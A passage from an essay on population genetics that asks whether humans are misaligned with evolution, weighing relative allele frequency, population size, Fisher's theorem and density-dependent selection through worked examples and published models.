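Simon's aliases and his persistence after the hospital's refusal are better evidence of effort, although they do not show whether he wanted descendants, attention or something else. A donor could have about half as many children without deceiving anyone. The European Sperm Bank limits most of its donors to 75 families. In Belgium, 38 women had 53 children from Donor 7069's sperm, or 1.4 each, and at that rate 75 families would have about 105 children. Banks reject many applicants, but most of the men who could try this never apply.

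Cannell thought that prolific sperm donors supported his side, citing men who go to great lengths to donate for little or no money and some who commit serious crimes to father more children. He also cited Elon Musk as someone on course for very high genetic success without consciously aiming at it. TekhneMakre accepted most of the extreme donors as real examples, along with women who freely decide to have a dozen children, but thought such people were very rare. TekhneMakre rejected Musk as an example because Musk could have had far more children by donating sperm.

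Cannell also objected to using the maximum as a standard. He wrote that the greatest possible fortune might be about $100 trillion, yet nobody describes people with $100 billion as failures at being rich. This is a fair point about scores. But someone who wants money does not usually leave a large cheque uncashed, and TekhneMakre's complaint was that people pass up similarly easy opportunities, often knowingly.

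The most extreme version of the test is an offer to make all of humanity copies of one person. Every allele that person carries would then have a frequency of at least 50 per cent, and most would be fixed. If people valued their genes' share above everything else, this would be the best offer they could receive. TekhneMakre felt revulsion at the idea and expected that others would too. Soares, writing as So8res, put a similar question to his readers and said that genetic fitness was certainly not something he would give up his own atoms for. Most people would surely agree with them, though neither writer ran a survey.

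### From a million to ten

One of Cannell's readers described an allele that cuts a population from a million to ten while spreading to every survivor. Its frequency is 100 per cent, the highest possible score by TekhneMakre's measure, which seems to make relative frequency an absurd measure of fitness. The reader also asked what the measure would show if the allele wiped out the species altogether. Then p would be zero copies divided by zero copies, which is undefined.

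The collapse reduces the number of copies even of the allele that spread. If the allele started at 1 per cent in a species with two copies of each locus, it had 20,000 copies in the population of a million. In the population of ten, it accounts for all 20 copies. Its frequency has risen a hundredfold, while its number of copies has fallen by a factor of a thousand.

Earlier in the thread, when someone suggested that extinction is a "failure mode", TekhneMakre asked by what standard. Another commenter added that selection is not a person and does not try to avoid extinction. When given the example of a million and ten, that commenter said a simulation or a convincing argument in which gene B spreads would change their mind, but gene B does not spread with the numbers used above.

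The change in an allele's frequency depends on how many offspring its carriers leave now, compared with everyone else. Suppose two alleles each give their carriers a 5 per cent advantage, but one will ruin the habitat in 200 generations. Until then, both spread at the same rate, because the future damage does not affect anyone's current fitness. Williams made this point in 1966, when he wrote that natural selection cannot anticipate extinction and take steps to avoid it.

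TekhneMakre used allele frequency to predict which alleles spread. The example of a million and ten doesn't count against that use, since an allele that behaved as described would take over. The example would refute the use of allele frequency to measure how well a species is doing.

Relative allele frequency can explain many of the defences that genomes have against transposons and similar elements without selection on larger units, which is how Cannell explained them. A *gene drive* is a genetic element that more than half of its carrier's offspring inherit, so it can spread even if it harms the carrier. An allele at another locus that blocks the drive spares its carriers this harm, so they leave more offspring and the blocking allele spreads.

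This explanation does not work for every kind of harm. An allele that cancelled the damage gene A does to the whole species would help carriers and non-carriers equally, so its relative frequency would not rise. Ordinary selection within a population therefore tends to produce defences against elements that harm their own carriers, but leaves the species exposed to alleles like A. Here Cannell does need competition between groups, which works well only under fairly narrow conditions.

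### No score for a species

Relative frequency can't answer the question that Cannell wanted to ask, which is how well humans have done. Within any population, the mean of relative fitness is

w̄ = p × W_A / W̄ + (1 − p) × W_a / W̄ = W̄ / W̄ = 1

Mean relative fitness is 1 whatever happens to the population. In the gene A example, it is 1 in generation 50, when the species is growing by 7 per cent a generation, and in generation 188, when the species is shrinking by 16 per cent. It is also 1 for humans, for gorillas and for the last few members of a species about to die out.

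Population growth doesn't raise the relative frequency of the genes that define the human species either. Cannell wrote in the comments on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that the single correct measure of success is the fitness of a set of genes, in this case the human species. Every human carries the alleles that define the species, so each of those alleles had a frequency of 1 when there were five million people and would still have it if there were only fifty.

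Cannell challenged TekhneMakre to say whether humans were an evolutionary failure. Relative allele frequency doesn't show whether a species is a failure or a success, so anyone who makes either claim about humans needs another measure, such as headcount or survival.

TekhneMakre's charge that humans fail to maximise the relative frequency of their genes can therefore apply only to individuals. A couple who raise four children instead of two roughly double their share of the next generation, but if every couple does the same, the population doubles and nobody's share changes. Simon's hundredfold gain likewise depended on other men not competing with him, since a limited number of women want a donor. If everyone cared only about their genes' share, mean relative fitness would still be 1, and the only visible result might be a larger population.

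## The case that neither measure is a goal of evolution

At first, Cannell and TekhneMakre both assumed that evolution has a goal. Cannell thought humans had done very well at it, and TekhneMakre thought they had done badly. A third view is that fitness, however one measures it, only describes how selection is going and is not a goal. TekhneMakre moved to a version of this view partway through the dialogue with Cannell, and Kaj Sotala (2023) argued for another version in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*.

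### The moth breeder

Sotala imagines breeding moths for light colour. At one locus, allele B1 makes moths lighter and B2 makes them darker. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of B1, 48 have one of each allele and 16 have two copies of B2, so the frequency of B1 is 0.6. The breeder lets all the moths with two copies of B1 breed, three quarters of those with one copy and half of those with none. Each moth chosen to breed contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation.

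The 120 copies of B1 become 5,400, so W for B1 is 45. The 80 copies of B2 become 2,600, so its W is 32.5. The mean is 40, and the new frequency of B1 is

p′ = 0.6 × 45 / 40 = 0.675

The breeder was aiming for light moths, not for a fitness of 45. That figure only measures how strongly the breeder favoured one allele over the other. A breeder who preferred dark moths would have given B2 the higher fitness. Sotala points out that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing, and concludes that natural selection also selects for particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it does so.

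Selection can also reverse direction. Most peppered moths in England used to be light, which hid them from birds. Dark moths became more common in some industrial cities after soot blackened them, and light moths took over again when the pollution fell. Sotala's other example is bacteria that make a toxin together with its antidote and kill neighbours that have neither. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy, so strains that make only the antidote spread. With the toxin gone, the antidote is a waste too, and strains that make neither spread. A strain that makes both can then kill all the others, and the cycle starts again.

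A commenter, leogao, objected that the breeder's choice of colour causes that colour's higher fitness, whereas nobody picks a colour in the wild. Dark moths spread in a sooty city because they survive better there. Survival and reproduction therefore seem closer to what natural selection optimises than any particular colour does. This is a good objection to Sotala's description of the favoured traits as, in an important sense, "chosen at random". The switch from light to dark moths could not have been predicted just from knowing that selection had favoured light ones, but it could have been predicted from knowing that birds eat the moths they can see.

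leogao also compared the changing traits to tactics in AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents stops working once they learn to answer it, but the program earns its reward for winning throughout. Sotala replied that AlphaGo's rewards consistently shaped it towards winning positions, whereas selection on the bacteria first favours making the toxin and then favours not making it. In each phase, though, the strain that spreads is the one leaving more descendants, so the bacteria fit leogao's comparison fairly well. Sotala's reply works better for human minds. Selection never gave people surviving offspring as their only motive. It gave them many motives, and some of these, such as a wish to make art, have only an indirect connection to offspring.

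### Families before contraception

Sotala disagrees with the simple story suggested by Soares's remark about condoms, in which people wanted sex, sex produced children, and contraception broke the link. A human infant needs years of care, so the desire for sex alone could never have produced surviving descendants. People also want to have children and protect them, and they had ways of limiting their families long before modern contraception.

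Sotala's evidence comes from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different societies raise children. The Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and abandoned the rest in the jungle. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers have smaller families than farmers. They have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, while farmers' children can work.

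Sotala infers that selection led people to weigh children against other things, so they have small families when children are a burden and large ones when children are an asset. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning modern people to forager-like habits. If so, this weighing is producing small families now as it always has in such conditions. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children, while the other 78 per cent had or wanted them.

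Another commenter, gwern, replied that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. The Ayoreo figure is also unlikely to be typical of foragers. Ayoreo women customarily had several brief affairs before settling into a marriage, and often buried the babies that resulted.

A larger problem is that killing a newborn may save an older sibling whom the mother could not otherwise feed or carry. Parents who do this could end up with at least as many surviving children as they would have had otherwise, whereas a well-off couple who stop at one child usually could have raised another. One reader noted that forager societies did not have fertility below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself, but many rich countries now do. Sotala acknowledges the fall in birth rates but gives more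 weight to most people still wanting children, and doubts that such a short period shows much. The anthropology shows that limiting families is an old practice, but it is much weaker evidence that people's old motives still affect reproduction roughly as they used to.

Sotala accepts that behaviour can persist after its effect on fitness has changed, and objects only to the stronger claim that people now do things completely unrelated to what selection favoured. leogao answered that the argument had only ever required the weaker claim.

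### What TekhneMakre gave up

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* begins by arguing that they are. Partway through, TekhneMakre decided that Cannell was right to reject this claim, but for the wrong reason. Cannell thought that humans satisfied evolution's *utility function*, a rule that ranks outcomes by how desirable they are. TekhneMakre now thought that evolution had no utility function, at least not of the kind that matters here.

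TekhneMakre called that kind an *agent-utility function*. It ranks long-run futures and belongs to something that plans and acts to bring about the better ones. People have such goals, for example a flourishing civilisation that makes art and understands the world. By contrast, a program that searches for computer chip layouts with short delays may find an exceptionally good one, but it has no preference about the rest of the world. TekhneMakre put evolution in the same category as the program because evolution does not plan ahead when it produces organisms.

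This led TekhneMakre to separate two relationships that the word "misaligned" had covered. An agent is *values-misaligned* with its maker if the maker is also an agent and the new agent acts against the maker's goals, as when a machine built to tend a garden paves it over. An agent is *selection-misaligned* with a process if the process selected strongly for one thing and the resulting agent pursues another. Nobody can be values-misaligned with evolution, because evolution is not an agent. But TekhneMakre held that humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage, and that this was enough to preserve Soares's argument in a better form.

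### Direction without a destination

Cannell argued that evolution does have a utility function. An engineer using an evolutionary algorithm chooses how to score candidate designs. The program copies and varies the designs and lets those with better scores leave more copies, so the designs improve by that score. In nature, the physical environment determines how many offspring each organism leaves. Cannell defined an optimiser as any process that uses energy to push a population of replicators in a consistent, non-random direction, and he called that direction its utility function. He said that the utility function of genetic evolution is fitness in the current environment.

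He also proposed measuring how much optimisation has taken place by how much the record of all the DNA that has ever existed could be compressed. If a detailed simulation could predict the fitness of any genotype, someone could use it to compress the record, because much of the record would follow from which genotypes reproduced best. A record of random DNA could not be compressed at all.

TekhneMakre agreed that evolution optimises in this sense, but denied that having a direction means preferring some long-run futures to others. The harmful gene A spreads by the same rule in every generation, whether the species is growing or dying out.

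Even the direction may be less consistent than Cannell's definition suggests. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (Buskirk, Rokes and Lang, 2020) examines one of about 600 yeast populations that evolved in the laboratory for 1,000 generations. New strains repeatedly took over this population, yet a clone from generation 1,000 lost in direct competition with the ancestor. The explanation resembles Sotala's bacterial cycle. The ancestor carried a virus that makes a toxin and protects its host from it. By generation 335 the yeast had lost the toxin but kept the protection, and by generation 1,000 it had lost the protection too.

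In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, Greig and Ono (2021) concluded that natural selection can reduce fitness. This is true relative to the ancestor, although each new strain had an advantage over its rivals at the time. Such effects may be common. If one strain beats a reference strain by 30 per cent and another beats it by 10 per cent, subtraction predicts that the first will beat the second by 20 per cent. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) tested such predictions in trios of microbial strains and found several were wrong, typically by around 20 per cent in either direction.

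Cannell could reply that the other strains are part of the current environment. But then the direction changes whenever those strains change, so it cannot be used to rank the populations at the start and end of a long history.

### Fisher's theorem

The best biological argument that selection has a goal comes from a theorem that Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, published in 1930. According to the theorem, the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Variance cannot be negative, so selection either raises mean fitness or leaves it unchanged.

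In the moth example, the three groups average 100, 75 and 50 eggs or sperm per moth, and the overall mean is 80. Dividing by this mean gives relative fitnesses of 1.25, 0.94 and 0.63, which have a variance of 0.047 across the 100 moths. If the chosen moths mate at random and the breeder keeps the same rule, the next generation's mean is 83.75, an increase of 4.7 per cent.

Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, uses the theorem to argue that adaptations have a purpose. Individuals with higher fitness contribute more to future generations, so organisms come to look as if someone had designed them to maximise fitness. Where relatives affect one another, organisms seem designed to maximise inclusive fitness. Gardner claims only that biologists make useful predictions by asking what an ideal design would do, not that organisms succeed perfectly. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive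 fitness* (2026) likewise calls the idea an "incredibly useful approximation".

The theorem covers only the change due to selection. Fisher called all other change deterioration of the environment, where the environment includes the behaviour of other members of the species. In the example of gene A, selection raises mean fitness by about 0.02 per cent at generation 50, because carriers do better than non-carriers. The extra copies of A lower everyone's fitness by about 0.13 per cent in the same generation, so mean fitness falls overall. Gardner's own example, in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours and make life worse for everyone, has the same structure.

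One of Sotala's readers made a related point about selection that lowers mean fitness. In game theory, players who each pursue their own payoff often leave everyone worse off, and nobody concludes that they were not pursuing it. Falling mean fitness is therefore evidence against selection working for the good of the species, an idea Gardner also rejects, but it does not refute his claim about individuals.

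Philosophers have doubted that claim for other reasons. Birch (2016), in *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness*, concluded that Fisher's theorem does not establish a biologically significant principle of maximisation. He recommended looking for principles that hold under particular conditions, then checking whether those conditions applied when a given trait evolved. In *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), he distinguished using optimal design as a research method from claiming that organisms are close to optimal. He doubted the second because how close organisms come to the optimum depends on factors such as how stable the environment is and how genes produce the trait. Okasha, in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, thought that the theorem makes selection an optimiser only in a weak sense, and that comparing selection to goal-directed choice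 is misleading.

Gardner's argument therefore gives biologists a good reason to ask what an eye or a mating call is for, but it does not show that evolution as a whole has a goal, and it does not support the case for absolute population size.

### More than one number

In *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004), André Ariew and Richard Lewontin questioned whether there is a single quantity for selection to maximise. They argued that no single measure of reproductive fitness predicts evolutionary change in every case.

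Average offspring number fails as a measure of fitness in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. One type of organism leaves two offspring every year. Another leaves one in odd years and three in even years, which also averages two. If each organism lives for a year, the first type has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants after ten years and the second has 3⁵ = 243, so the steadier type takes over even though the averages are equal. (The entry gives 512 for the first type, which is the nine-year figure.)

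When generations overlap, expected lifetime offspring alone does not show which type gains share, because timing also matters. Smith and colleagues consider organisms that give birth at rate b and die at rate d, so expected lifetime offspring are W = b/d and the growth rate is r = b − d. Suppose a fast-living type has b = 0.2 and d = 0.1 per day, while a slow-living type has b = 0.02 and d = 0.01. Both have W = 2, but starting from 100 individuals each, the fast type reaches about 14,800 after 50 days and the slow type only about 165. If each type's birth and death rates are swapped, both have W = 0.5, and after 50 days the slow type has about 61 individuals while the fast type has probably died out. Which type gains share can therefore depend on whether the population is growing or shrinking.

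Smith and colleagues deal with this by separating *assigned* fitness from *derived* fitness. A modeller assigns short-term quantities to a genotype, such as birth and death rates, and derives a long-term result, such as the probability that the genotype takes over. Their main example is Haldane's work on new mutations. He assigned W = 1 to the ordinary members of a constant population and W = 1 + s to carriers of a new mutation, and derived the chance that the mutation escapes early extinction.

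Call this chance π. Fisher had shown in 1922, according to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, that carriers of a new mutation can be treated separately from everyone else while they are rare. The mutation dies out only if none of the first carrier's offspring founds a lasting line. If offspring numbers vary at random around the mean in the standard way (a Poisson distribution), then

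1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π)

When s and π are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)π + π²/2. Cancelling the matching terms leaves sπ ≈ π²/2, so π ≈ 2s. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* checked this result by simulating a single new variant in a population of 250,000, with 200,000 repeats for each value of s. The results were close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s increased. At s = 0.5, Haldane's rule gives a survival probability of 100 per cent, while the full equation gives 58 per cent.

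If offspring numbers have variance σ², a new mutation with selective advantage s has a chance of about 2s/σ² of establishing itself. A mutation with s = 0.01 and a variance of 1 has a 2 per cent chance. One with s = 0.02 and a variance of 4 has only a 1 per cent chance, although its carriers leave more offspring on average. The second mutation therefore has a higher assigned fitness than the first but a lower derived fitness.

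Even derived measures can disagree. Smith and colleagues simulated a plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil, in a place where no seedling can reproduce in one year out of twenty. On empty ground, a germination rate of about 80 per cent gave the fastest long-run growth, but a much lower rate gave a newcomer the best chance of lasting 20 generations.

A model that assigns only relative fitness does not specify how many offspring each individual has. The population size must therefore come from outside the model, and fitness values from different populations cannot be compared. Smith and colleagues ask only which strategies tend to evolve and do not claim that natural selection maximises fitness under any of its definitions.

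### Selected for what?

If evolution has no goal, Cannell can no longer treat population size as a measure of evolution's success. The human population has still grown enormously while people pursued what they wanted, which should interest anyone who cares whether the species survives. TekhneMakre can no longer claim that people who pass up chances to reproduce are failing by evolution's standard. The equation for allele frequency still predicts which alleles will spread, and people still mostly pursue things other than spreading their own.

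TekhneMakre's new term does not settle the dispute with Sotala, because whether people are "selection-misaligned" depends on what X is. If X is leaving more copies than rival alleles, nearly everyone is selection-misaligned. If X is a set of traits such as hunger, sexual jealousy and love of children, most people are not, because they still have those motives and act on them. Sotala used this reading to answer gwern, who had asked why so few men donate sperm. There were no sperm banks when human motives evolved, so selection never favoured donating to them.

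Both readings are true of the past, when love of children spread because parents who had it left more descendants. They lead to different expectations in new circumstances. How people behave when a sperm bank opens depends on the motives they already have, but which motives will be more common after a thousand generations of sperm banks depends on who donates.

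## When natural selection raises population size and when it lowers it

Cannell could give up the idea that evolution has a goal and still defend population size as a measure of fitness. If the alleles that spread mostly make a species more numerous, population size is a fair guide to what selection has been doing. TekhneMakre's gene A is a counterexample, but it is invented and doesn't show how often selection works that way. Biologists have argued about this since the 1930s, and the answer depends mostly on how individuals of one genotype interfere with individuals of another.

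### Selection for carrying capacity

The equation for allele frequency leaves out population size, N, so tracking both quantities requires a second equation. Day's *Modelling the Ecological Context of Evolutionary Change* pairs the two equations. For asexual organisms, the new frequency is still p × W_A / W̄, and the new population size is N × W̄. When crowding hurts some genotypes more than others, W_A and W_B depend on N and N depends on them, so a modeller has to solve both equations together.

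According to Travis, Bassar and colleagues (2023), in *Density-Dependent Selection*, the ecologist Robert MacArthur argued in 1962 that the genotype that multiplies fastest wins in an empty habitat, while the one with the highest *carrying capacity* (K, the population size at which births and deaths balance) wins in a full one. He therefore predicted that selection in crowded populations would make them larger.

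The logistic model, the simplest description of a population filling its habitat, shows why. Let R be a genotype's growth rate per head, meaning births minus deaths, so that R = 0 is replacement (the equivalent of W = 1). Let r be its growth rate when the habitat is empty. For two genotypes A and B that share a habitat holding N individuals in total,

R_A = r_A(1 − N/K_A)

R_B = r_B(1 − N/K_B)

Suppose that B is the only type present and has levelled off at K_B = 1,000, where R_B = 0. A mutant A appears with K_A = 1,100 and r_A = 0.1. Its growth rate is 0.1 × (1 − 1,000/1,100), or about 0.009, so it spreads. This raises N above 1,000, which makes R_B negative. B dies out, and the population settles at 1,100. A mutant with the same r but K = 900 would have a growth rate of about −0.011 and would die out. Each successful replacement therefore makes the population larger.

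As long as the habitat stays full, r affects how quickly this happens but not whether A or B wins, so A would still have won with half of B's r. When something keeps emptying the habitat, r matters more. Roughgarden (1971), in *Density‐Dependent Natural Selection*, found that mild environments favour a high K at the expense of r, and harsh seasonal ones favour the reverse.

Brian Charlesworth, who published on the same problem in 1971, later extended the result to populations with a mixture of ages. Baldini (2015), in *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, states Charlesworth's conclusion as the rule that selection maximises population size under density dependence. The rule assumes that crowding lowers survival or fertility, that the population settles at a steady size, and that a genotype's fitness depends only on how many individuals there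 are, whatever their genotypes.

Even then, selection may maximise something other than the total number of individuals. Charlesworth allowed different ages to contribute differently to crowding, so the maximised quantity could be the number of breeding females, or a total that gives larger animals more weight. If only adults compete for nest sites, selection raises the number of adults, but the number of young could rise or fall.

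Russell Lande, Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther showed in 2009 that a version of the rule survives when good and bad years alternate at random. If σ² is the variance in growth rate that the weather causes, a logistic population averages

K × (1 − σ²/2r)

and the genotype with the highest such average wins. Take σ² = 0.04. A genotype with K = 1,000 and r = 0.1 averages 800 individuals, and one with K = 900 and r = 0.2 averages 810. The second wins despite its lower carrying capacity, because it recovers faster after bad years. Engen, Lande and Sæther (2013), in *A Quantitative Genetic Model of r- and K-Selection in a Fluctuating Population*, extended the theory to traits that vary continuously, such as body size, while still assuming that fitness doesn't depend on the frequencies of the types.

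This is the best theoretical support for Cannell's measure, because in these models a genotype's equilibrium population size predicts whether it will take over.

### Unequal neighbours

Mallet, in *The struggle for existence*, points out that MacArthur implicitly assumed that an individual suffers equally from a neighbour of its own genotype and a neighbour of the other. The two equations above therefore use only the total population size, N. Mallet replaces N with separate crowding effects for each pair of genotypes, and selection can then lower population size instead of raising it.

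In one of his examples, genotype A levels off at 50 individuals when it lives alone, and genotype B levels off at 100. A also grows more slowly in an empty habitat, at 0.03 compared with 0.05, but it competes more strongly. Each A individual slows B's growth 2.3 times as much as another B would, while each B individual slows A's growth only 0.44 times as much as another A would. When the first A appears among 100 Bs, its growth rate is 0.0036, so A spreads. Once there are 50 As and hardly any Bs, B's growth rate is −0.007, so B continues to decline. A replaces B, and the population falls from 100 to 50.

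Natural selection can lower population size even without aggression between individuals. Travis and colleagues describe two mutants that both displace the resident genotype. One turns food into offspring more efficiently, which makes the population larger. The other finds more food, which can make the population smaller because it leaves less food in the habitat.

Invented figures show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose that food grows logistically up to 1,000 units, with a growth rate of 1 a month when it is scarce. It regrows fastest, by 250 units a month, when the animals keep it at 500 units. A resident animal eats 0.2 per cent of the standing food each month and needs one unit a month to replace itself. It eats exactly one unit a month when the standing food is 500 units, so the habitat supports 250 animals.

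A mutant that eats 0.4 per cent of the standing food each month gets two units at first and spreads. Its numbers grow until the food falls to 250 units, when the old type gets only half what it needs and dies out. With so little left to regrow from, the food replaces itself at only 187.5 units a month, which feeds about 188 animals.

The efficient mutant eats 0.2 per cent of the food a month, like the resident, but needs only half a unit. It too spreads until food has fallen to 250 units, and the same 187.5 units a month then support 375 animals. If both mutants arose in the same habitat, selection would favour neither, because their growth rates are identical at every level of food, even though one allele leads to a population of 375 and the other to 188.

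Travis and colleagues point out that the smaller population doesn't contradict MacArthur, because any given level of food still supports more mutants than residents. That is true, but it changes MacArthur's result from a claim about population size to one about the ability to persist when food is scarce. Selection increased that ability, while the population fell from 250 animals to 188.

In this example, finding food faster raises population size as long as the animals leave more than half of the food standing, and lowers it once they leave less. For the same reason, fishing harder can increase a fleet's yearly catch up to a point and then reduces it.

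### Fisher's theorem and the missing term

Fisher's theorem allows such declines because it covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection. In 1972 George Price defined that part precisely as the change that comes from shifts in allele frequency while each allele's average effect on fitness stays the same. It equals the *additive* genetic variance in fitness, the portion of the variance that those average effects account for.

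Fisher attributed the deterioration that offsets this gain to "undirected changes", such as mutations and shifts in geology, climate or other living things. In *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) infer from this wording that he wasn't thinking of density- or frequency-dependent selection. They think the deterioration comes from changes in the make-up of the evolving population itself.

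Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, separate the two parts for a pair of asexual genotypes, using a model in which time runs continuously:

change in mean fitness = genetic variance in fitness + effect of frequency dependence

The first term is p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B)². The second is the rate at which p changes, p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B), multiplied by the average effect of a change in p on the fitness of the individuals present. If an increase in p reduces their fitness on average, the second term is negative whenever A is spreading, and it can be larger in magnitude than the first.

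In their example, B has a constant fitness of V(1 − s), while A's fitness, V − ap, falls as A's frequency p rises. With V = 1.5, a = 0.6 and s = 0.2, B's fitness is 1.2 and A's is 1.5 − 0.6p.

| Frequency of A | Fitness of A | Mean fitness | Genetic variance | Frequency-dependence term | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.224 | 0.0052 | −0.0013 | +0.0039 |
| 25% | 1.35 | 1.2375 | 0.0042 | −0.0042 | 0 |
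| 40% | 1.26 | 1.224 | 0.0009 | −0.0035 | −0.0026 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mean fitness peaks at 1.2375, when A makes up a quarter of the population. A still has a higher fitness than B there, so it keeps spreading until it reaches 50 per cent, where the two are equal and mean fitness is back at 1.2, its value before A appeared. At 40 per cent, an individual that carries A instead of B gains 0.06 but lowers the combined fitness of the other carriers of A by 0.24. As with gene A, selection depends on the individual's gain and not on the loss to others.

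The population in this example grows throughout, because fitness in a continuous-time model is a growth rate and 1.2 is far above zero. The direction can change if a worse climate lowers the fitness of both genotypes by 1.22. The difference between them stays the same, so A spreads along the same path. Without A, the population shrinks at a rate of 0.02. It grows while A makes up between about 8 and 42 per cent of the population. But A keeps spreading, and by the time it reaches 50 per cent the population is shrinking at 0.02 again.

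Svensson and Connallon also modelled a population in which the best trait value keeps shifting as the climate changes. Frequency-dependent selection helped the population keep up when it pushed the trait in the same direction as the climate did. In most of the scenarios they considered, though, it lowered the fastest rate of change that the population could survive.

### Back to replacement

A rise or fall in mean fitness cannot last. A population of 1,000 that grew by 1 per cent a generation would have about 10⁴⁶ members after 10,000 generations, but crowding would stop its growth long before then. A shrinking population becomes less crowded and either stabilises at a smaller size or dies out. Mean fitness therefore returns to replacement level in any population that lasts, however well or badly its members use their habitat.

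A population can level off at different sizes depending on how its genotypes compete. Svensson and Connallon show this with a model that Peter Smouse published in 1976. Two genotypes each grow at a rate of 0.1 in an empty habitat, and each individual lowers the growth rate of its own type by 0.0001, so either type alone levels off at 1,000. If individuals of different types compete half as strongly as individuals of the same type, the two coexist at a total of 1,333. If the types eat completely different foods, the total is 2,000. Growth at equilibrium is zero in all of these cases, so mean fitness is the same even though population size differs. Svensson and Connallon therefore suggest also measuring a population's fitness by the size it can sustain.

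In this model frequency dependence raises the population, because each type does best when it is rare and the two end up sharing the habitat. Parvinen and Brännström (2016), in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, studied another case in which selection benefits the population. Animals search for breeding sites, and in the simplest version a site produces young only if a single animal occupies it. At first every animal settles wherever it lands, so many sites have two or more occupants and produce nothing, and the population swings up and down. Selection favours animals that refuse occupied sites, only because they leave more young.

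When a lone occupant has 16 young, their equations give an average of about 2.9 animals per site if everybody settles at the first opportunity, compared with 16 once everybody is choosy. The swings disappear too. Avoiding a neighbour is good for the animal that does it and good for the neighbour, so the interests of the individual and the population coincide. (In other versions of the same model, where animals need company in order to breed, the evolution of choosiness occasionally wipes the population out.)

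### Growth, efficiency and competitiveness

*Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions* (Masel 2014) sorts these cases by dividing fitness into three parts. The first is r, how fast a genotype multiplies when there is room. The second is K, which Masel uses to mean efficiency, so a high-K genotype needs less territory per individual. The third is c, the ability to beat other members of the population in contests for territory or mates.

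Masel's main complaint about MacArthur is that his equation combines efficiency with competitiveness. If a mutant needs less territory than its neighbours, it leaves a little territory free, and any individual can take it. MacArthur's equation gives the entire benefit to the mutant. Masel corrects this by dividing each genotype's numbers by its own K:

R_A = r_A(1 − N_A/K_A − N_B/K_B)

R_B = r_B(1 − N_A/K_A − N_B/K_B)

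The brackets are now identical. With equal r, a genotype with K = 1,100 has no advantage over one with K = 1,000, even though a population of the first would be a tenth larger. Masel concludes that such thrift can evolve only through selection between groups. Selection within the population doesn't favour waste either, unless waste brings some other benefit, such as faster breeding.

The efficient mutant in the food example spread because it used the food it saved to produce more of its own offspring instead of leaving that food for others. Efficiency raises an allele's frequency when the carrier itself benefits from what it saves.

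Competitiveness has the opposite pattern. In Masel's model, a genotype's competitiveness, c, affects births only through its ratio to the population's average, and it matters more as the habitat fills. If 80 per cent of the territory is in use, a genotype whose c is 10 per cent above average has 8 per cent more births. As the genotype spreads, the average c rises towards the genotype's own, and the advantage disappears once every individual carries it. If the trait does not reduce any other component of fitness, the population size, N, is the same at every stage.

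Masel's best examples of purely relative competition come from sexual selection. A female chooses the best of the males nearby. If an allele for a more attractive song spreads from a few males to all of them, the number of birds does not change, because the females still choose among the same number of males and the habitat still has the same number of nests. Males can also gain by faking a sign of quality, which favours females who detect the fake, and this contest can continue indefinitely without affecting population size.

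Dieckmann and Ferrière describe alleles that help males win mates but reduce survival or fertility in females. Such an allele spreads if the gain in mating outweighs the losses averaged over both sexes. The males' extra matings do not increase the total number of offspring, because they come at other males' expense, but the harm to females reduces it.

| What the allele does | Its share | Population size |
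|---|---|---|
| Lowers the death rate of its carriers | rises | rises |
| Gets more offspring from the same food | rises | rises |
| Leaves territory free for anyone to use | no change | would rise if the allele were common |
| Finds more food | rises | rises, then falls as food becomes scarce |
| Wins contests at no cost | rises | no change |
| Wins contests at a cost to births or survival | rises if the gain exceeds the cost | falls |

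The case in the top row may be common. In Masel's model, a genotype with a birth rate of 0.10 and a death rate of 0.04 has r = 0.06 and fills 60 per cent of the available territory. An allele that cuts the death rate to 0.03 raises r to 0.07 and occupancy to 70 per cent, an increase of a sixth in both. Several experiments have found r and K changing together. Mallet cites an analysis of 128 studies in which pollutants reduced both, almost in proportion. An allele for resistance to one of those pollutants would presumably raise both.

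There is also evidence for the bottom row. Masel cites fruit flies that evolved in crowded conditions and became better competitors but multiplied more slowly when there was room. Killifish from crowded waters were better competitors than those from uncrowded waters and had a lower r, but their carrying capacity (K) was no higher. Under MacArthur's theory, the crowded fish should have had a higher K, so Masel takes this as a reason to distinguish competitiveness from efficiency.

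Biologists disagree about which kind of allele is more typical. Mallet expects genotypes within a species to differ mainly in their basic birth and death rates, and only slightly in how they crowd one another. If so, most selection within species should raise population size at least a little. Dieckmann and Ferrière think that frequency dependence is normal, and that the conditions under which evolution maximises any fixed quantity are "infinitely rare" in the mathematical sense.

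Both could be right. A slight inequality in crowding is enough to break the exact rule, but it might shift the final population by only a fraction of a per cent. Until somebody measures how large these inequalities are in a given species, its population growth is poor evidence about which alleles have been spreading.

### Evolutionary suicide

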